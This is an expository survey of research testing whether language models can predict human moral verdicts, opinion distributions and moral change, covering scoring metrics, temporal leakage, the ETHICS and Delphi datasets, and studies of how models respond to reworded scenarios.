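# Testing whether language models can predict moral judgments and moral change

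## What the tests try to predict and how a prediction is scored

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Much of that text records what people approve of and condemn, and researchers have begun to use language models to predict moral opinion. In a typical test, the model receives a short description of an act, such as a nurse lying to a dying patient, and estimates how people rate it. In other tests, the model estimates the share of a country's population that gives each answer to a survey question, or how those shares changed between two dates.

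A moral verdict is a judgment that a described act is right, wrong or somewhere in between, usually expressed as a rating or a choice. An opinion distribution is the share of a population that gives each answer to a question. Moral change is a shift over time in a population's verdicts, whether or not the shift is for the better. Moral progress is moral change that counts as an improvement by some standard, which anyone claiming progress has to name.

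### Three targets

A test can ask a model to predict what people say about a moral question now, what they will say later, or what they would accept after adequate information, argument and time to think, which is called reflective endorsement. A survey measures current opinion. To check a prediction about later opinion, researchers must wait for a later survey or use old surveys whose results the model has not seen. Nobody can observe reflective endorsement directly.

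The correct prediction can differ by target. In an invented example, 70% of a country calls an act wrong today, 55% will call it wrong in twenty years, and 80% would call it wrong after informed discussion. Each row below shows one possible model output and its error on each target, in percentage points.

| Model's output | Opinion today (70%) | Opinion in twenty years (55%) | Opinion after informed discussion (80%) |
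|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| 55% | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| 80% | 10 | 25 | 0 |

Every row is perfect on one target and wrong on the other two. The perfect forecast of the future does worst on reflection because, in this example, opinion drifts one way over time and discussion moves it the other way. That could happen if the act became more convenient over the twenty years and people stopped thinking about it. If discussion had also brought the figure down to 55%, the same forecast would have scored perfectly on both targets, and the score couldn't have shown which one the model was tracking. Only questions on which drift and reflection lead to different figures can show that.

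### What "on reflection" means

The best-known account of reflective equilibrium comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from considered judgments, which are verdicts reached while reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the result. The person then looks for general principles that would account for those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one of them, and keeps adjusting until they agree. In the narrow version, the principles do little more than organize the judgments the person began with. Rawls preferred the wide version, in which the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theory from fields such as psychology and economics. In this version, even a firm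 conviction is only a "provisional fixed point", and a person's sense of justice may change radically.

The outcome of this process is hard to predict because people may give up the judgments they start with. Even a perfect record of today's judgments may not determine where the process ends. Rawls also doubted that anyone could ever consider all the principles and arguments, which would leave no finished equilibrium to check a prediction against.

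Ideal observer theories instead hold that an act is right if and only if an imagined judge, who is fully informed or, in the stronger versions, omniscient, would approve of it. Roderick Firth gave the best-known defence in 1952, and Richard Brandt adopted the approach in his early work. The obvious objection is that no human can know how an omniscient judge would react. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) replied that people need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, which doesn't require occupying its standpoint, much as one can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. Kawall requires only that the predictions be reliable, not that anyone can prove they are.

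That is roughly the job a language model would have to do, but a test has to show that the model is reliable, and nobody can build up a track record against an observer who does not exist. There is also no agreed way to idealize a person. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on such theories, mentions added intelligence, will-power, dispassion and empathy, as well as consistency and coherence. A person idealized for dispassion may well reach different verdicts than the same person idealized for empathy.

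The question matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, because of a proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gives the example of a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. He proposes that a very powerful AI should similarly act on what humankind would wish if people "knew more, thought faster", had become more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together", wherever those extrapolated wishes converge.

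Yudkowsky named three things that can weaken an extrapolation of what a person would want. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got the banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, who might readily accept it or find it incomprehensible. Coherence across people also depends on the strength and clarity of their preferences, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Even an exactly right percentage for opinion after reflection would therefore leave out things this proposal needs, such as how strongly people hold the view.

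He also wanted the process to "encapsulate moral growth" far enough ahead to identify present practices that later people would look back on with horror. If the system could not predict human moral judgments, the attempt should fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly". On this view, a model must be able to predict moral verdicts, but doing so shows only that it has avoided one early failure.

The nearest measurable stand-in for reflective endorsement comes from deliberation studies, in which people receive information, discuss a question and then answer it again. The 80% in the invented example is a result of this kind. An afternoon or a weekend of discussion falls far short of wide reflective equilibrium and covers, at best, the shorter distances on Yudkowsky's scale.

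### Getting a prediction out of a model

In the simplest method, researchers give the model a case and a scale, ask it for a number on that scale, and compare the number with the average human rating.

There are more ways to get a model to predict a distribution of opinions, and the choice matters a great deal. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three. Because a model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, researchers can look up the probabilities of the answer letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one. They can also have the model write a sequence of 30 answers, as if 30 people had replied in turn, or ask it directly for percentages.

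In a toy trial, the prompt gave the exact chance that a biased coin would land heads. The models' probabilities for "heads" were still badly off, while their written-out strings and stated percentages were much closer. The same pattern held on surveys of political and cultural opinion and on a new survey of interest in books. The percentages GPT-4 stated missed the human distribution by 0.229 on average, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Its letter probabilities missed by 0.550, and a blind guess that gives every answer an equal share missed by 0.363. Whether GPT-4 beat the blind guess therefore depended on how the researchers read its prediction, a lesson about method that isn't limited to this now-old model.

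These figures come from prompts that steer the model towards a particular group. Persona steering is an instruction to answer as a group such as Democrats would. Few-shot steering adds several similar questions with the group's real answers.

Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning on survey data aims to predict what respondents say now. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,362 survey questions with about 70,000 pairs, each matching a subpopulation with its responses, and trained models to reproduce the response distributions. This reduced the gap between predicted and human answers by up to 46% compared with their baselines, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups outside the training set.

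The best way to get a prediction from a model may also depend on how the model was trained. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural-science tasks, most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when they stated percentages than when researchers sampled their answers one at a time. Models built on behavioural data tended to do better with sampled answers. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages.

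The gap between the two readings affects what we can conclude about a model from a good prediction. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, treat stated percentages as what a model knows about a group and letter probabilities as what it would answer. They asked Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B to answer World Values Survey questions as members of national groups. On average across the models, the answer with the largest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest letter probability on 37% of the questions. A model could therefore describe a country's opinion well but choose a different answer when asked to respond as a citizen of that country.

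A model can therefore predict a moral verdict without holding it, just as a pollster can accurately forecast a town's vote without sharing its politics. An accurate estimate of how many people condemn an act doesn't show what the model would answer if asked for its own judgment, and it shows even less about what the model would do. Liu and colleagues use "behaviour" to mean choosing a letter on a questionnaire, which is very different from what a system does when it carries out a task and nobody has posed a moral question.

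### The scores

Correlation is a suitable way to score predicted ratings. The usual measure, Pearson's r, divides the covariance of the model's and people's ratings by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A high correlation doesn't require the ratings to agree, so a model that rates every act exactly one point more harshly than people do still gets r = 1. A model can also get a high correlation on cases that range from murder to rescuing a child if it sorts the extremes correctly, even if it orders the disputed cases in the middle more or less at random.

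Accuracy is the share of cases on which the model's choice matches the most common human choice. In the invented example, 70%, 55% and 80% are all majorities for "wrong", so all three outputs count as correct on all three targets, and accuracy does not distinguish between the outputs.

A distance between two distributions keeps the information that accuracy throws away. Total variation, the measure behind the GPT-4 figures above, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares and halves the sum:

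TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who give answer k, and qₖ is the model's estimate of that share. With only two answers, this is the gap between the actual and estimated shares for either answer, so 70% against 55% gives 0.15.

Total variation ignores the order of the answers, which matters on a scale from "always wrong" to "never wrong". Wasserstein distance accounts for order by multiplying the share of people in the wrong place by the number of steps they would have to move. Suppose a model misplaces 20% of a population on a four-point scale (again an invented case). Total variation is 0.2 whether those people are one step away or three, while Wasserstein distance is 0.2 for one step and 0.6 for three. Liu and colleagues divide this distance by the largest possible number of steps and subtract the result from 1, which gives scores of about 0.93 and 0.80.

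A good distance score can mislead. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages matched local opinion, without instructing the model to imitate any country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion on these questions is spread almost evenly over the answers, and the model's stated percentages were also fairly even.

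Cosine similarity compares two profiles of numbers by treating each as an arrow from the same origin and measuring the angle between them. The formula is a·b / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a benchmark built on nine centuries of text, where each profile holds 19 numbers that describe a model's moral leanings. When every number in the profiles is positive, a poor prediction can still score high. Shares of 55/45 and 80/20, the worst miss in the invented example, are 25 points apart but have a cosine similarity of 0.90.

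### Forecasts of change need a baseline

Moral opinion often moves slowly, so a model's forecast can be close to the true figure and still be worse than a forecast of no change. If the invented population drifts evenly from 70% to 55% over twenty years, it moves 0.75 points in the first year. A forecast of "still 70%" for that year misses by only 0.75 points, so a model that misses by one point has done worse.

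That assumption is the persistence baseline, the forecast that nothing changes. A prediction of moral change counts only if it is more accurate than this baseline. Over the full twenty years, persistence misses by 15 points. A model that forecasts 64% misses by 9, so it gets credit for a 6-point improvement. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applies the same logic to forecasts of events, but uses a human crowd as the baseline. A model's score is the crowd's squared error minus its own, so a model that copies the crowd gets zero.

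A model that beats persistence has captured the direction of the drift and something about its speed. A straight line through two earlier surveys can do the same without accounting for anyone's reasons. A surface trend is a regularity in what people say or write that can be extended in this way. A forecast that does no better than the straight line is no evidence that the model has captured more than a surface trend.

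### Temporal leakage

Waiting twenty years for an answer is impractical, so researchers usually test models on the past. Retrodiction means estimating an opinion from a past year when nobody measured it, or when the researchers have hidden the result from the model. Hiding the result is difficult because the model may have been trained on later text. Suppose a model from 2025 has to predict, as if from 1990, what share of Americans would accept same-sex marriage in 2015. Its training text includes the polls, the Supreme Court ruling and twenty-five years of argument. This problem, called temporal leakage, occurs when a model has information from after the date it is supposed to be predicting from, which lets it recall the answer instead of forecasting it.

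A survey result can leak to a model that has never seen the result itself. Zhang and Stadie trace the leak to a common cause: the later state of the world determines the outcome and also shapes what people write afterwards, so text that never mentions the question still contains hints of the answer.

Even a small leak can badly distort a test. In the working model, leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the truth. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the leak-free error, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times as large. With the invented numbers, a leak-free forecast of 70% against a truth of 55% has a squared error of 225. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 62.5%, reduces the squared error by three-quarters, to about 56. Under total variation, the error falls in proportion to w, so the same leak would halve it, which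 is still enough to ruin a test.

The way researchers set up a test can also leak the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could confirm a "no". Tests of moral change run a similar risk if researchers pick issues on which opinion famously moved, because a model can then score well by predicting change every time. Search tools can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to dates before 2020 and still got pages about American electoral politics, a subject that became associated with the date through the events of 2021.

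Instructing the model to ignore what came later does not fix this because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge date from after the cut. The usual check, which compares scores on questions from before and after the end of the training data, is also unreliable. Zhang and Stadie ran it on five flagship models, using only questions whose outcomes came too late for any of the models to have memorized, and four still failed. A model legitimately has more information about the period just before its training data ends, and the check cannot distinguish that advantage from leakage.

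On their analysis, leakage can be detected using a reference from outside the test. One such reference is the training cutoff. Real predictive skill should fade gradually across that date, so a sudden jump in error there points to leakage. This is little help for questions about opinion in 1970 or 1870, which all fall decades before the cutoff. The other reference is a second model that never had access to the outcomes. For long-run moral change, that means a model trained only on text from before the date in question. Such a model may be much weaker than the one being tested, and then a gap between the two could reflect a difference in ability as easily as leakage.

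## Matching human verdicts on written scenarios

Early language models couldn't judge a written scenario on request, so researchers trained them on human verdicts and then tested them on scenarios held back from training.

### ETHICS and Delphi

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Paid online workers wrote most of the scenarios, often in pairs that differ by a few words. In one pair, a man sees someone running for the lift and either holds the door or presses the button to close it. Other workers relabelled the examples, and the researchers removed those on which the workers disagreed. The longer commonsense examples came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the narrator of a story was in the wrong. The researchers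 used only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. ETHICS therefore tests whether a model can predict verdicts that almost everyone shares.

The best model of 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test, where random guessing gets 24.2%. It averaged 47.9% on a harder test, which the researchers had filtered to reduce superficial cues in the wording. On commonsense morality, where guessing gets 50%, RoBERTa-large scored 90.4% on the ordinary test and 63.4% on the harder one, so a good part of its success on the ordinary test probably came from such cues.

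Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 stories on which Reddit users were split, and checked whether models were less confident about these than about the clear ones. The score is the chance that a model is less confident about a random contested story than about a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa-large scored 69%. ALBERT-xxlarge, which had the best average on verdicts, scored only 56%. It could often predict the majority's verdict, but its confidence barely indicated how divided users were.

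The Allen Institute for AI released a larger attempt, Delphi, in 2021. It answers short queries with phrases such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). They compiled this collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from four existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that accompanied the release, the Norm Bank kept the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged.

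Delphi matched the crowdworkers' label on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples that were not in its training data. It also adjusted its answers to context, judging that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. GPT-4 scored 79.5%, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict moral judgments. The comparison favours Delphi, though, because it was trained on more than a million examples of the task, while GPT-4 was given none. When the researchers put examples in the prompt for the older GPT-3, its score rose from 60.2% to 82.8%, so much of the gap may come from familiarity with the Norm Bank's labelling conventions.

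Delphi's public demo opened on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), and drew millions of queries in its first few weeks, by AI2's own count (2021). Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reported that users soon got it to approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy" and to rank being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* adds that Delphi rated it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and users soon had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

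Delphi could score 92.8% and still fail in public because its test examples came from the same datasets as its training examples. Crowdworkers who write about everyday life rarely weigh genocide against general happiness, and Jiang and colleagues later said that the Norm Bank had too few trade-offs of this kind. They also tested for bias with about 8,000 statements that gave a human right to some group, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these statements, but only 0.2% when they said that people *should have* the right. The researchers took this as a sign that Delphi had also learned people's aspirations. At the least, it suggests that adding one word can change whether a model describes how people are treated or how they ought to be treated.

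The Delphi project took its method from Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments and look for patterns in them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi does not complete a reflective equilibrium, in which principles can also overturn judgments. Its accuracy measures how well it predicts the judgments from which reflection would start. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that even this modest description is wrong, because a machine that gives verdicts can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This objection applies more to releasing Delphi than to testing it, and the public's queries suggest that many people did treat it as a moral authority.

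### GPT-3.5 and the 464 scenarios

By 2023, a general-purpose model could match human verdicts without special training. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, July 2023) compared ratings from GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) with average human ratings of 464 scenarios from five psychology papers published between 2015 and 2022. The papers' subjects included employees who misbehave off duty, bad deeds that people read about repeatedly, and the morality of fictional characters. The acts ranged from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car.

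The researchers set aside 16 further scenarios as examples. *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, a review of such studies, reports that each prompt contained an instruction, four of these examples drawn at random, and the new scenario. The ratings ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Across the 464 scenarios, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human averages at r = 0.95, and GPT-3.5 did better than Delphi.

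Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgment may be an easy case for a language model, because people's verdicts depend heavily on a few features that a scenario usually states outright. These are whether someone acts on purpose, whether damage follows, and whether the victim is vulnerable. A model that picks up these features will get most ratings about right, even if it hasn't captured people's reasons.

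The reported misses fit this explanation. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Both cases involve a conflict, between loyalty and sportsmanship in the first and between avoiding direct harm and protecting comrades in the second.

Within one of the five sets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for men, for women and for every age group. This doesn't show that the model can distinguish between these groups, because a single list of ratings would correlate highly with both men's and women's ratings if they rated the scenarios in nearly the same way.

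### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves open

Suppose that people and a model rate ten acts on the same scale from −4 to 4 (all the numbers are invented).

| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a neighbour for money | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Beating a dog for fun | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Stealing a pensioner's savings | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Reporting a friend for benefit fraud | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Breaking a promise to one friend to help another | −0.5 | 0.5 |
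| Lying to a dying patient to spare him distress | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Telling a friend that her husband is unfaithful | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Caring for a sick neighbour | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pulling a child out of a river | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The model puts all four close cases on the wrong side of zero and in reverse order. The correlation is −1 on those four alone but 0.95 over all ten. Pearson's r depends on squared distances from the mean, and the six obvious acts account for about 98% of the sum of those squares, so the close cases have little effect on it.

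A correlation of 0.95 leaves open whether GPT-3.5 went wrong in the middle of the scale. Recalculating the correlation for only the scenarios with human averages near zero would test this.

Averaging over raters raises a correlation too. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true average ratings across scenarios, and τ the standard deviation of individual ratings around the average for a single scenario. A model that predicts every true average perfectly will correlate with the observed average of n raters at

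r = σ / √(σ² + τ²/n)

If σ and τ are both 2 points, this perfect model's predictions correlate at 0.71 with one person's ratings and at 0.99 with the average ratings of 40 people. The second correlation is higher, even though the predictions are the same, because averaging removes the disagreement between raters, which the model never had to predict.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows both effects, though it studies personality traits in chatbots rather than moral verdicts. People and language models rated the same 300 samples of chatbot output. The two sets of ratings for guardedness correlated at 0.60 for single samples and at 0.78 after the researchers averaged the ratings across each chatbot's samples. The researchers also chose samples to widen the range of scores, which they warn raises the agreement figures.

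An average also doesn't show how much people agree. The average rating of an act is 0 if everyone rates it 0, but also if half rate it −4 and half rate it 4, and a model that answers 0 gets a perfect score in both cases. Dillion and colleagues accept that language models approximate averages better than variation, and that a given model can stand in for only one participant.

### Disputed cases

Testing how models do when people disagree requires keeping the individual verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas, with 51,776 verdicts from commenters, from the same kind of Reddit forum that supplied ETHICS, but kept the contested ones. For each dilemma, they asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as commenters had given, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that judged the behaviour acceptable.

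The best single models, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, were off from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and the best Claude models by 28. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the error slightly, to 22 points. Models came close where nearly all commenters agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 points, often because they gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", almost every time. A flat guess of 50% would have been far more accurate on those dilemmas but very inaccurate on the clear ones.

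Two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. The researchers sampled the models' verdicts one at a time instead of asking for percentages. A model that always answers "acceptable" might still estimate, if asked, that 45% of people would disagree. The models also read shortened retellings of the stories, while the commenters had judged the originals, and missing details matter most in close cases.

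*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of organ allocation, found that models can look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), only Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, both agreed closely with people and showed human-like hesitation over ambiguous scenarios.

Disagreement also limits how high any score can go. If 70% of people call an act wrong, nobody can correctly predict a randomly chosen person's verdict on it more than 70% of the time. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had three people judge each of 500 items from ETHICS and compared the majority verdict with newer models' verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 88.9% of the items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. Agreement among the human judges was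 88.1%.

These figures don't show that the models have reached the human ceiling, because the human figure measures agreement between pairs of people, while the models' figures measure agreement with a majority. With three judges and two possible verdicts, pairwise agreement of 88.1% means that the judges were unanimous on about 82% of the items and split two to one on the rest. An average judge then matches the majority about 94% of the time. This overstates the judges' lead over the models, since each judge's own vote helps to make the majority, so the fair human figure is somewhere below 94%. All three models have since had successors, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

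Machidon and colleagues also asked for reasons. When a person and a model each picked the moral principles that made an act wrong, 35% of the principles picked by either were picked by both. The figure was 42% for two people and 69% for two of the leading models. People differ a good deal over reasons even when they agree on verdicts, and models differ from people only a little more than people differ from each other. The leading models agree with each other much more than people do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports a similar split. People's and models' judgments of a whistleblower's character correlated at 0.90 to 0.95, but their views of the whistleblower's motives differed.

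### Whether the models had seen the answers

A model may score well because its training text included the test, a problem called data contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the evidence that contamination inflates scores back to work on GPT-3 in 2020. Contamination resembles temporal leakage, but it can occur without information from the future.

Dillion and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorized the scenarios by giving it the opening words of a scenario and checking whether it reproduced the rest. This test can detect word-for-word memorization. It would miss a model that can't reproduce a scenario but was trained on a summary of how people rated it, or on many similar scenarios with the verdicts attached.

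Russo and colleagues used stories posted between July and December 2024, which they describe as later than the GPT models' training data. They had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's typical language, then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from that forum. They kept only the 7.2% of stories that it never attributed to the forum, so the remaining dilemmas may be unusual for the forum.

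The risk is greater in the 2026 comparison by Machidon and colleagues, which used items that had been public since 2020. They collected new human verdicts but kept the original wording, so a model could match the new verdicts by recalling the old labels wherever the two agree. A stronger check would change the wording in ways that also change people's verdicts, because a model that relies on memory should then still give the old answer.

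### Predicting the average better than individuals do

Even if a group's average opinion is easier to predict than an individual's, someone who can state that average more accurately than almost any member of the group knows something about the group. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*.

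The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate the scenarios were, from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 scenarios, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. In 2025, the researchers asked four models to estimate the average American rating, asking each question five times and averaging the answers. They treated each model as one more participant and compared its average distance from the group's ratings with that of the other participants.

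| Model (month tested in 2025) | Average miss, in points | People it beat | People it beat with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (May) | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (August) | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 (August) | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column matters because people could answer only in whole numbers. GPT-5's estimates correlated most strongly with the human averages, with an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91 against 0.89 for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at ranking the scenarios, but its estimates had a larger average error.

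Strimling and colleagues point out that the models estimated the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. The typical standard error of 0.32 points, with about 40 raters, implies that individual ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Someone who minds gum-chewing in church more than most people do will give a rating far from the average without being wrong about what others think. The researchers answer that rating appropriateness means reporting a shared norm, so a person whose rating strays from the average has misjudged the norm. That seems reasonable for belching in a lift. The researchers also say that future studies should ask people to predict the average, which would show how much of the models' lead comes from the difference in tasks.

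The errors suggest that the models weren't simply recalling published ratings. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Across all 555 scenarios, correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so pooling several models would cancel only part of the error. The sample was also American, and *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which compares 90 societies, shows why that limits the findings.

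Larger models also tend to come closer to average human opinion on moral dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The distance from human preferences scaled as model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about a fifth closer. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models.

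Predicting the average is therefore a real ability that few individuals may match, but its value depends on the question. For everyday manners, the average rating is more or less the norm, so a person who departs from it has made a mistake. That isn't true of capital punishment or the treatment of animals, where someone far from the average may have thought about the issue longest. An eighteenth-century opponent of slavery could have ranked near the bottom if scored by distance from the average opinion of the day.

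## Changing the wording and asking for motives

If a model has learned why people condemn an act, its prediction should change when that reason disappears from the scenario. Researchers can check this by altering one detail at a time, or by asking for both a verdict and the motives behind it.

### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 of the 464 scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had closely matched people. The new versions kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

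GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur each rated both sets ten times. Centaur is Llama-3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The models got the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange wording was not a mistake.

In one original scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". People rated this −2.94 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.90. Changing the wording to "to shave him" turns a humiliation into something closer to a favour. People's average rose to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, to −3.82. When a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became one to release "rightfully" convicted prisoners, people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

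| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

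The near-perfect agreement on the original scenarios was easy to achieve because all 30 acts were clearly good or clearly bad. No average human rating fell between −1.96 and 2.40. A model that rated every good act 4 and every bad act −4 would have had a correlation of 0.99 with the published human averages.

The reworded scenarios are a harder test. Here the persistence baseline ignores the rewording and reuses people's ratings of the originals, which correlate with their new ratings at 0.54. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better than this baseline. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, but with only 30 scenarios, a lead of 0.1 or less could easily be chance.

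Part of the drop in correlation would be expected even if the models' errors had not grown, because the human averages varied less on the reworded scenarios. Their standard deviation was about 1.3 points, compared with about 2.9 on the originals, and errors of a given size lower a correlation more when the true values lie close together. If the models' errors had stayed the same size and were unrelated to the human averages, the narrower spread would have reduced a correlation of 0.97 to about 0.87, and one of 0.99 to about 0.95. The models' correlations fell much further, to between 0.46 and 0.64.

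Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. That fits the beard and prisoner examples but overstates the results as a whole. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, while people's average rose from −2.78 to 1.24. The model's rating moved in the same direction as people's but stayed negative. On average, Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more than half as much as people's, and their ratings of the reworded scenarios still correlated significantly with people's. But these two models didn't respond to the changes in the same way as people, since separate regression lines for people and for each model fitted the ratings significantly better than one shared line.

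Centaur's result also suggests that more human data might not solve the problem. Centaur is a Llama model trained further to predict human behaviour, but it did only about as well as the original Llama model.

Some of the reworded scenarios are absurd, which weakens the test. In one, a person closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and in another, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People disagreed more about most of the reworded scenarios than about the originals, and it isn't obvious what a considered judgment about the mosquito would be. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026. The results are good evidence that a correlation of 0.99 can hide a failure to follow meaning, but they can't show how often current models fail this way.

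### Changes that should make no difference

Researchers can also reword a case without changing its meaning, and a consistent judge should then give the same verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on scenarios that escalate level by level, with five paraphrases at each level. In one scenario, the model decides whether to recommend a sale. Most models recommended it less often as the scenario escalated, but the Llama and Mistral models hardly changed. GPT-5.4 recommended it less and less often up to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth. In another, about a financial technology company, GPT-5.4 always followed added context that settled the dilemma, but it was unreliable when the case remained ambiguous. Newer models therefore still have some trouble with consistency, although this doesn't show that they would repeat GPT-4o-mini's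 mistake about the beard.

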